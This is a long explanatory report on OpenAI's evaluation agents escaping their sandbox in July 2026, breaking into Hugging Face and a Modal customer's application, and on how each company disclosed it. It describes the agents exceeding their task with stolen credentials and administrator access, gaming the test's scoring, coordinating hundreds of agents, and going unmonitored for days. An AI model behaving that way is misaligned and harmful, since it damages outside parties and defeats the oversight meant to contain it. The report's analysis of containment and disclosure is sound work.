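# How OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face agent incident widened in 2026

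## What happened in July 2026 and who had to be told

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, did not intend this and did not notice the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on July 21. Later disclosures showed that the incident also involved four accounts on four other services and a customer of the cloud firm Modal Labs, and then, in August, that there had been warning signs going back to May. The fullest record is the 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

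### The companies and the test

Developers use Hugging Face to publish models and datasets and to download other people's. When the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, Nvidia's chief executive counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). More than 200,000 companies use the platform, so a tampered model there could spread widely. Modal Labs is a smaller New York company whose cloud platform provides computing infrastructure for AI work (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's models took over an application that a Modal customer was running there.

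The models were working as agents, meaning that each had a task and could act on a computer to complete it, such as by running commands or calling websites. Their task came from ExploitGym, a benchmark, or fixed set of problems, on which developers can compare models' hacking ability. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) builds the benchmark from 898 known security flaws in real programs, including Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In each task the agent receives the flawed code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must turn these into a working attack. A successful attack gives access to a secret string, the "flag", which the agent submits as proof. A second AI model then reads the attempt to check that the agent exploited the intended flaw and did not find an easier way to get the flag.

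The tasks are hard. In tests by Wang and colleagues with a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best, completing 157 of 898 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with 120. University researchers designed the benchmark, ExploitGym. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the co-authors, and the companies commented on the design and helped with access to their models. OpenAI used its own machines for the run that went wrong, and ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in it.

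OpenAI also ran the test with reduced safeguards, switching off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its released models. It wanted to know the upper limit of what its models could do. With the filters on, a low score could mean either that the model cannot carry out the attack or that a filter stopped it from trying. Wang and colleagues had disabled safeguards in their main experiments for the same reason. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called the practice "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

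Saxe did criticise the containment, though he conceded that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the test looked poorly sandboxed and poorly monitored. (A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that keeps a program away from other systems.) These seem the right things to examine, because once a developer has removed a model's filters and told it to attack things, the sandbox and the monitoring are most of what protects everybody else's computers from it.

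Two models took part in the break-in. An unreleased one, which OpenAI calls an internal-only research model, did most of the hacking. It is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. Only a small number of staff used it. The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, running without its usual filters. OpenAI's report mentions a third model, also unreleased, whose agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems on July 19, but OpenAI treats that activity as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion.

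### From July 8 to July 20

The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but agents found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI used there and got out through it. Once online, they looked for material related to their tasks and collected credentials (passwords or access tokens) that were already exposed on the internet. They used some that belonged to Hugging Face users, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to get from ordinary user access to the company's internal servers.

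| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents in OpenAI's test environment reach the public internet. |
| July 9 | Agents take over an application that a Modal customer is running, which becomes a base for the attack. |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' exposed credentials and shares them with other agents. |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's internal systems and run their first commands there. |
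| July 12 | Agents hold administrator-level access and copy private benchmark files. |
| July 13 | Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face shuts them out. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, having learned of the breach from Hugging Face's notice, asks as a customer whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
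| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare findings, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |

The agents moved quickly on Saturday, July 11. OpenAI estimates that they took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

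Hugging Face thought the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test, which they expected to find there. That seems plausible, since the files the agents copied included private data from CyberGym, an older cybersecurity benchmark from which the ExploitGym team drew many of its tasks. METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that the agents could already produce the flags, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could pass the answers off as honestly earned. This second explanation has better evidence behind it, because METR and Redwood Research had the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from recovered logs. Under either account, the agents were cheating on a test, and neither group describes an attempt to harm Hugging Face for its own sake.

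The last rows of the table matter most for OpenAI's later disclosures. The July 19 alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own research systems and, as far as anyone at OpenAI could tell at the time, was unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI was still running ExploitGym that day, six days after the intrusion had ended.

A day later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI has not identified and calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. Identifying who or what had carried out the intrusion therefore depended on combining evidence from both companies.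 Hugging Face had spent most of a week on the case without identifying the models. OpenAI had known of the break-in since Hugging Face's notice, but didn't know until July 20 that its own models were involved.

### How much damage

Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. It covers about 17,600 recorded actions, according to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of those actions failed, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true total may be higher.

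According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also changed one private repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached the live service.

The effect on Hugging Face's users was much smaller. The company found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they had opened were technical data about search queries. In its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. The notice's phrase "a limited set of internal datasets" fairly describes the data but not the extent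 of the access, since an intruder with administrator rights and the company's credentials could have done much more than these agents did.

Published accounts give different lengths for the attack, mostly because they time different things. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* gives both usual figures, four and a half days for the whole campaign and about two and a half inside Hugging Face. The longer one runs from the first action that Hugging Face recovered, early on July 9, to the last, on the afternoon of July 13. The shorter one starts with the entry into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, Hugging Face's own wording on this point was wrong at first and the company corrected it, which may explain some of the confusion. Neither figure includes July 8,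 when OpenAI's records show agents on the internet just after midnight. Counting from then gives about five and a half days.

### Accounts and platforms

In a July 28 update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) distinguished two kinds of break-in, and much of what it said later depends on this distinction. In a platform-level compromise, an intruder gets into the service's own systems. In an account-level compromise, someone uses one customer's account without authorisation, but those systems stay intact.

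Hugging Face and Modal show the difference. At Hugging Face the agents ran commands on the company's own servers and took the company's own credentials, so the platform was compromised. At Modal, a customer had put an application online in such a way that anyone could run code through it without logging in. The agents used that opening and took control of the customer's corner of the service. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune that the breach involved no flaw in Modal's systems, and OpenAI's report agrees. (Strictly speaking, the agents did not need to steal a login at Modal. The case still belongs on the account side of the line, because the harm stopped at one customer.)

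The distinction is real, but it describes how far the intruder got into a service, not how serious the consequences were. The agents used the application on Modal to launch the attack on Hugging Face. Their first foothold at Hugging Face was a handful of users' credentials, so on July 10 an observer could have called that an account-level compromise too. When a developer reports "only" account-level access, the account holder has less reason to feel reassured than the owner of the service.

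### The four audiences

After an incident like this, a developer has four groups to inform. The first is the victim, here Hugging Face. The second is the other affected parties: Modal and its customer; Organization 1 and the person or company whose account the agents used there; and the Hugging Face users whose credentials were circulating. The third is the authorities, meaning the police and any regulators with a claim to know. The fourth is the public, including other AI developers running similar tests.

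In its public notice of July 16, Hugging Face promised to contact any affected partners and customers directly and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies.

Notification usually means telling an affected party or an authority directly, and a public statement is a poor substitute for it. Someone whose access token is in a forgotten public file has no reason to connect a blog post about Hugging Face with that token. Notification can't replace a public statement either, because a private warning to Hugging Face leaves other developers unaware that their own sandboxes may have the same weakness, and a police report is normally confidential. The FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked about the case in late July.

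OpenAI wrote on July 28 that it would notify "service owners directly" about the four other accounts. If a service owner doesn't pass the message on, the customer whose credentials the agents used may never find out, because OpenAI's public statement doesn't name the services.

The audiences also differ in how much certainty they need. Hugging Face could act on a list of stolen credentials alone, and OpenAI contacted it about them on July 20, before establishing that the two companies were investigating the same incident. A public statement that OpenAI's models had broken into another company required stronger evidence. OpenAI made that statement the next day.

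## The first two statements: Hugging Face on July 16 and OpenAI on July 21

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday, July 16, three days after shutting the agents out. It wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The agents had come in over a weekend through the part of the platform that processes uploaded datasets, and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials belonging to the company's own services. Hugging Face had closed the openings, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. It was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

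Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were or which model powered them. It said someone might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safety rules, or might be running an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Both explanations assumed that an outsider was misusing AI. The company did not raise the possibility that a developer had switched off the safeguards on its own models for a test.

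Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier lab, one of the few developers of the most advanced models, because the agent was so sophisticated (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*). If Hugging Face already suspected this on July 16, it was right to leave the suspicion out of its notice, since sophistication alone is weak evidence for accusing anyone. Delangue sounded less sure of having suspected a lab in an August 2 interview (CBS News, 2026, *Transcript*). He said that a cyberattack brings to mind nation states and hacker groups, not "a company like OpenAI".

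Hugging Face's notice described a system, apparently built on a tool for security research, that took thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. A large automated test of hacking ability would look much like that from the outside, so the description was a clue for anyone who ran such tests. But Hugging Face did not publish the technical traces it had collected, such as server and account names, which other companies could have looked for in their own records. There are decent reasons to hold these back, because a server name may belong to another victim and the police had just received the case. The drawback is easier to see in hindsight, since one of the traces turned out to be the name of an OpenAI server. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had spotted that name by July 16.

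Much of the notice concerned Hugging Face's difficulty analysing the attack with commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This was useful advice for other defenders, and it got a lot of attention. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on July 20, focused on the AI-run attack and the Chinese model that helped to investigate it. The public still did not know who the attacker was.

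### How OpenAI found out

By then OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in touch through OpenAI's customer enquiry of July 17, but neither knew that the intruder was OpenAI's own test.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving access rights in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI later said it had no sign of a link to Hugging Face at that point, which is plausible from the alert alone. But people at OpenAI had read about an unidentified hacking agent two days earlier, and the company's own hacking agents were now behaving in ways nobody had intended. Perhaps the people who wrote to Hugging Face were not the ones who handled the alert.

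OpenAI connected the two cases when it asked Hugging Face, as a routine courtesy, to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, wrote that a favourite detail of OpenAI's August talk was that the company learned it was responsible while asking the victim for help. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same order of events. The matching server name and storage account then made coincidence unlikely.

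Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, reports a gap of roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation. Nine days passed between the entry on July 11 and the exchange on July 20. OpenAI moved quickly once it had made the connection, and published its statement on July 21.

### What OpenAI admitted

The headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", omitted the fact that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more direct on social media, writing that "we had a significant security incident".

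The text under the headline was more direct too. In the first paragraph, OpenAI admitted that its own models had driven the intrusion during an internal test, in which they had been set to refuse fewer hacking requests. It then described the escape and the break-in, and said that the models had moved through its research systems to reach a machine with internet access and had inferred on their own that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. It also conceded that it needed better protections and monitoring during tests.

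These are serious admissions for a company to make a day after learning the facts, and the main ones have held up.

OpenAI's statement did not make clear how many models were responsible. It described them as a combination "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. When asked about this later that week, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune only that the company had mentioned two of them, Forlini reported. The August report listed two models for the Hugging Face intrusion.

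OpenAI was also too confident about motive. It wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym, though after one day it had seen only a small part of the evidence. OpenAI was right that the models were trying to pass a test, but METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents could already produce the flags and were mainly looking for the scoring method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post from late August, adds that OpenAI's version of the scoring never checked how an agent had got its answer, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

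### "Unprecedented"

OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Hugging Face had described it in similar terms, though Delangue more cautiously called it "possibly the first of its kind".

AI models had escaped sandboxes before. Kahn and Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that Anthropic had already reported a case in which its Mythos model reached the internet during a test and emailed a researcher. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI had described another escape only a day earlier, in which a pre-release model posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The July incident was new because the models went on to break into another company. In its August report, OpenAI made a narrower claim, calling this the first known case of a group of AI agents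 attacking without authorisation. That claim is better because an earlier case would disprove it.

The word also makes it harder to blame anyone for failing to prepare, because it implies that the event had no precedent. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that talk of an AI acting on its own takes pressure off the company, when people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Cools went too far in adding that the system had followed specific instructions, since OpenAI had told the models to attack test targets and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. But his point about responsibility stands, and Tom's Hardware quoted the security specialist Jake Williams making a similar one, calling the escape a control failure.

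OpenAI wrote that its "primary lesson" was that safety and security must keep pace with advancing capabilities. This is true, but it emphasizes how good the models have become, and OpenAI wrote much less in the statement about why nobody noticed what the models were doing.

### The partnership

OpenAI presented the response as a joint effort. It thanked Hugging Face for its "rapid and close collaboration", said the two were investigating together, and closed with a quotation from Delangue. It had also added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives selected defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work. This directly addressed Hugging Face's complaint about blocked models. OpenAI also encouraged other defenders to apply to the programme, in the same statement that admitted its models had hacked Hugging Face.

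The cooperation was real. Delangue said on July 21 that he had spent the past 24 hours working with OpenAI and strongly believed that it had meant no harm. That assurance was worth a lot to OpenAI, since Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. (That day The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.)

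Delangue's quotation is a weaker endorsement than its position suggests, however. Delangue thanked OpenAI for the collaboration and then argued that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Hugging Face's business is open AI models, while OpenAI keeps its leading models closed. Four days later, Delangue publicly asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including releasing the details of the hack, and for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reported.

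The two companies also described the attack differently. The Record noticed that OpenAI said the models got in with stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face had described a malicious dataset. Both descriptions were correct, because the agents had used the credentials to upload datasets that exploited the flaws. Neither statement explained this connection, but by July 21 the companies had been sharing their findings for only a day.

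### Who discovered the activity

OpenAI wrote in its July 21 statement that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The sentence ends a paragraph about the models reaching the internet and finding a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, so it is naturally read to mean that OpenAI's staff noticed the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini took it that way, writing that day that OpenAI had detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face to disclose it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* repeated the claim.

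The sentence has some merit. OpenAI's own tool raised the alert on July 19, and its staff traced the activity to the stored credentials. They contacted Hugging Face without waiting for anyone to accuse them. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, it would have learned of the theft from OpenAI that Monday. OpenAI also didn't claim to have been first. In the next paragraph, it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems before the two teams spoke.

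But according to the August report, the activity that set off the alert was aimed at OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The alert came on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the agents had stopped on July 13, there would have been no alert, and OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the server name. Even after the alert, OpenAI did not understand what its agents had done until Hugging Face replied about the credentials. OpenAI wrote in August that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

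The fairest reading is that OpenAI found out on its own that its agents were misbehaving, but needed Hugging Face's help to discover that they had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could have said this on July 21. Although the investigation was at an early stage and OpenAI's staff knew few things for certain, those included the date of the alert and the exchange about the credentials.

The same ambiguity remained in August. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI wrote that on July 20 its investigation connected the activity to the Hugging Face incident, and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the technical report published the same day as that statement, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and made the connection afterwards. The difference is small, but it determines whether OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection or worked it out from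 Hugging Face's answer.

### What was missing

OpenAI gave no date for the escape, the break-in or its own alert, and did not say how long the models had been loose or how long it had taken to notice. It did not name the flawed software or describe what data the models had taken beyond "test solutions", and it mentioned no affected company other than Hugging Face. Hugging Face had also been vague about dates, writing only "earlier this week" and "a weekend". Forlini (2026) observed in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that, as of July 24, neither company had published the exact date of the attack.

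Some of these gaps are easy to defend. Working out when the agents first reached the internet meant going through many records, and Hugging Face was still assessing what they had taken. OpenAI had good reason not to name the software yet, because the vendor was still working on a fix and the name could have helped other attackers. OpenAI named the software a week later.

The missing alert date is harder to excuse. With it, readers could have seen that Hugging Face found the intrusion several days before OpenAI did. OpenAI also knew by July 20 that its agents had been using someone's account at Organization 1. It may reasonably have wanted to contact that service before saying anything in public, but it could still have written, without naming anyone, that it was checking whether the models had reached other services. Without that, readers had no reason to think that services other than Hugging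 Face might be affected.

Outside experts mostly wanted to know about the models' behaviour. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript and wondered whether the lead agent had known what its subordinate agents were doing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted more openness about how AI companies use their own models internally. Some of the criticism was overstated. The security company Penligent listed the assigned task and the reason for targeting Hugging Face as undisclosed, though OpenAI had addressed both at least briefly. On July 24 OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete,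 but gave no date.

### Why OpenAI published when it did

OpenAI said in the statement that it was sharing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened" and to show what models can now do.

The second half of that reason is stronger. Other developers could check their own test environments that day without knowing which software had failed at OpenAI. Hugging Face's users also learned that the intruder was not a criminal group planning to sell their data.

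OpenAI's statement gave defenders little practical help because OpenAI didn't identify the software to fix or the accounts or addresses to look for. Hugging Face had given them more to work with on July 16, when it explained how the intruder got in and told users what to do about their tokens.

OpenAI also had less choice about timing than its explanation implies. Hugging Face knew from July 20 who was responsible. It had already announced the attack, reported it to the police and told the public that the model was unknown, a statement it could hardly have left uncorrected for long. OpenAI's stated reason may still have been sincere, but the speed of its July 21 statement is weak evidence of how quickly it would disclose an incident that no victim had made public.

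## The Reuters report of July 24 on when OpenAI noticed

OpenAI's statement of July 21 left out when its agents had attacked Hugging Face and when its staff had noticed. Reuters published most of the missing dates on July 24 in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The reporters relied mainly on unnamed people familiar with the investigation, but they also had one named witness, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf.

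According to those sources, OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had heard about it. An agent had begun trying to break out around July 9, and the intrusion at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI's staff found signs of the escape in internal logs only on the weekend of July 18 and 19. Reuters also reported that one agent had left notes for later ones and that some earlier tests had run with monitoring disconnected, but it could not tie either to the attack.

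The story was awkward for OpenAI, which had written three days earlier that its security team discovered the activity "internally". An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its reporting contained "several inaccuracies", but she did not respond when Reuters asked her to describe them. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes a longer statement that OpenAI sent to the broadcaster. In it, OpenAI acknowledged "a lot of questions and speculative details circulating" and promised a technical report in the coming weeks, but again identified no errors.

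### How the story held up

Since OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, anyone can check most of what Reuters wrote.

| What Reuters reported | Reuters's source | What OpenAI wrote in August |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tried to break out around July 9. | Two unnamed people | Agents reached the internet on July 8. |
| The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. | Wolf | The same dates. |
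| Staff found signs of an escape over the weekend of July 18–19. | Two unnamed people | A monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19. |
| OpenAI realised its role only after Hugging Face's notice of July 16. | Two unnamed people | OpenAI made the connection on July 20. |
| The companies first communicated about the attack on or around July 20. | Wolf and three unnamed people | OpenAI asked about its own data on July 17 and about stolen credentials on July 20. |
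| Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. | One unnamed person | No mention of the FBI. |

Reuters was right about the main point. Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI's own report is strong confirmation, because the company had good reason to make that delay look shorter. Fortune (2026) listed the late discovery among the report's main takeaways, although Reuters had reported it a month earlier.

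Reuters wrote that at least a week had passed between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation, which if anything understates the delay. July 8 to July 20 is twelve days, and OpenAI has since described warning signs from May. iTnews reprinted the story as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, with a headline stating that OpenAI "did not notice for a week". That is about right if the week is counted from the end of the attack.

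The errors in the dates are small. July 9 is a day late for the first escape, though Reuters's sources may have meant a later one, since OpenAI's report describes agents getting through another layer of the sandbox that day. The weekend date for the discovery may be right. OpenAI's timeline uses UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco in summer, so the first hours of July 20 were still Sunday evening at its headquarters. OpenAI did not give the hour at which it made the connection to Hugging Face, so even that may have happened at the weekend.

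Reuters also missed OpenAI's customer enquiry of July 17. A more important mistake was to describe "the OpenAI agent" as a single program powered by two models. METR and Redwood Research later counted about 700 agents in the attack. Someone picturing one runaway agent would ask why nobody was watching it, but might not ask how hundreds of agents came to be working together. Reuters was not solely to blame, because OpenAI had itself switched between "the models" and "the model" in its statement of July 21.

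Reuters could not establish why OpenAI had started going through its logs. OpenAI says its own monitoring tool raised the alarm. This part of the account is the most favorable to OpenAI and has less outside support than the rest. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, so their review did not cover the alert. Hugging Face can confirm the exchange on July 20 but not what happened inside OpenAI the day before. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt the alert. OpenAI gave its time to the minute, and Reuters's sources also said that staff found clues in the logs that weekend.

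The two accounts differ more on why OpenAI took so long. Four people familiar with its practices told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. In August, OpenAI put more emphasis on its choice to monitor its models' written reasoning mainly when they did coding work inside the company, and less in research tests like this one. Both explanations could be true, but hiring more people to read alerts would not help if a test produced no alerts.

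Marley Smith, an intelligence specialist at the nonprofit World Ethical Data Foundation, asked in the Reuters story whether OpenAI had left the agent unattended or had seen what it was doing and failed to contain it. OpenAI's report supports the view that the agent was unattended during the days of the attack on Hugging Face.

### The FBI

Reuters' timeline for the FBI was already partly public. Hugging Face's July 16 notice had mentioned a report to "law enforcement agencies", four days before OpenAI contacted the company about the stolen credentials. Reuters added that these agencies included the FBI, a detail that rests on one unnamed person. The FBI declined to comment to both Reuters and Fox Business. Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation, and OpenAI's report does not settle the question.

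Some people retold the Reuters story in a way that suggested the FBI had helped OpenAI discover the breach, though Reuters did not write that. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, a post on the website Security Affairs, wrote that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement". That is true of the sequence, but it's easy to read as cause and effect. At least one later retelling online said the FBI called OpenAI with the news, which neither Reuters's story nor OpenAI's report supports.

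Fox Business made a different error. Reuters had written that OpenAI realised its role some time after July 16, but Fox Business gave the date as July 16 itself. That would mean OpenAI waited four days to tell Hugging Face after learning that its agents were responsible, which is a much worse accusation than being slow to notice.

On July 23, The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had itself informed the federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had not replied by the time of publication. About a month later, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company would share its technical report with relevant government authorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. That statement concerned a future document and did not reveal whom OpenAI had told in July.

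### Pressure from Washington and the AI industry

Rozen reported in *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) that, according to an official on July 23, President Trump's top technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Rozen did not report who briefed him. It may have been OpenAI, but the company had made its public statement two days earlier, so his own staff could have briefed him from the news.

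Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* reported that Altman was in Washington around the same time to push for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model. Reuters added that OpenAI's executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing as soon as this year. A story about OpenAI failing to notice its own agents was unwelcome for both efforts, though this doesn't show that either concern shaped the spokeswoman's reply.

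People in the AI industry asked OpenAI for far more detail on the day the Reuters story appeared, Forlini reported. Helen Toner wanted the company to share enough for others to learn from the case "rather than blowing past it". John Schulman wanted to know how the agent had rationalised its behaviour. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said the whole industry needed to prepare for more incidents of this kind. In the Reuters story, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do and why, called for government oversight, arguing that safety would not improve without it.

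None of the requests that Forlini quoted was about when OpenAI had noticed. This is a bit surprising, because how quickly a developer spots an escaped agent matters a lot to everyone else with a server on the internet, and OpenAI could have answered that question sooner than Schulman's. People may have read the July 21 statement and thought they already knew.

### "Several inaccuracies"

Judging by the August report, the spokeswoman was probably literally right. More than one agent took part, agents were online by July 8, and the companies had exchanged a message on July 17. But none of these corrections affects the main claim. In July, nobody outside the investigation could tell whether she was disputing a date or the whole story. People inclined to trust OpenAI had a reason to discount a mostly accurate account, while everyone else could ignore her because she hadn't named any specific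 errors.

The reply did OpenAI little good either. OpenAI's report reflects better on it than the versions in which the FBI broke the news or OpenAI kept quiet for four days, and a specific correction on July 24 could have prevented both. OpenAI later added dated updates to its July 21 post, but none identified an error in Reuters's story. When Deccan Chronicle covered the Alabama attorney general's investigation about a month later, it still summarised the discovery in Reuters's words.

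OpenAI's defence would be that it was still investigating. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on July 23 that the company was "really trying to understand everything that happened". This defence deserves some weight, since the investigators had a huge number of records to review and OpenAI had already been too confident about its models' motives on July 21. Also, when a company corrects three details in a news story, it seems to confirm all the others, including some that it may not have checked.

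However, a company that hasn't finished investigating can say "we can't confirm these dates yet". To call a report inaccurate, it has to know that particular things in it are wrong, and then it can usually name at least one. OpenAI could also have answered the central question, because by July 24 it knew when its monitoring tool had raised the alert and when it had compared findings with Hugging Face. Giving those dates would have confirmed Reuters's main point, which is perhaps why OpenAI didn't give them, but it would also have shown that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day and a half of the alert.

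The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* discusses the changes that both companies made to their accounts. It argues that a correction can be provisional if it is dated, because it then preserves what the organisation knew at the time, what changed and why. OpenAI could have published its best understanding on July 24 and revised it later, but it did not publicly explain how it had found out until a conference talk on August 5.

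OpenAI was more specific in September, after Reuters reported that another group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees had said that executives pressured them to keep quiet about it, and OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. The denial was narrow, but readers could at least see that it covered lawyers and left the claim about executives unanswered.

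## July 28: four accounts on four services and a Modal customer

On Tuesday, July 28, four days after complaining of unspecified inaccuracies in Reuters's reporting, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its July 21 statement. In one, it disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on four unnamed services besides Hugging Face. The same day, Modal Labs told reporters that the agents had taken over a customer's application. The two disclosures probably overlap, but OpenAI has not fully explained how.

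### The order of events

Hugging Face went first, publishing its technical timeline of the attack on Monday, July 27, according to the date on its own page. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* also dates the timeline to Monday, but Reuters dates it to Tuesday. Most reporters seem to have read it on Tuesday.

Hugging Face revealed in the timeline that the agents had first taken over someone else's sandbox on the open internet, then attacked Hugging Face from it. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they ran their first administrator-level command in the sandbox at 04:01 UTC on July 9, about an hour and a half after the first action that Hugging Face recovered. The original wording, which Willison quoted on July 28, said the sandbox was on "a third-party provider's infrastructure" but didn't name the provider. Hugging Face had reconstructed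 the attack from logs that the agents kept in the sandbox, so it could hardly have left the sandbox out.

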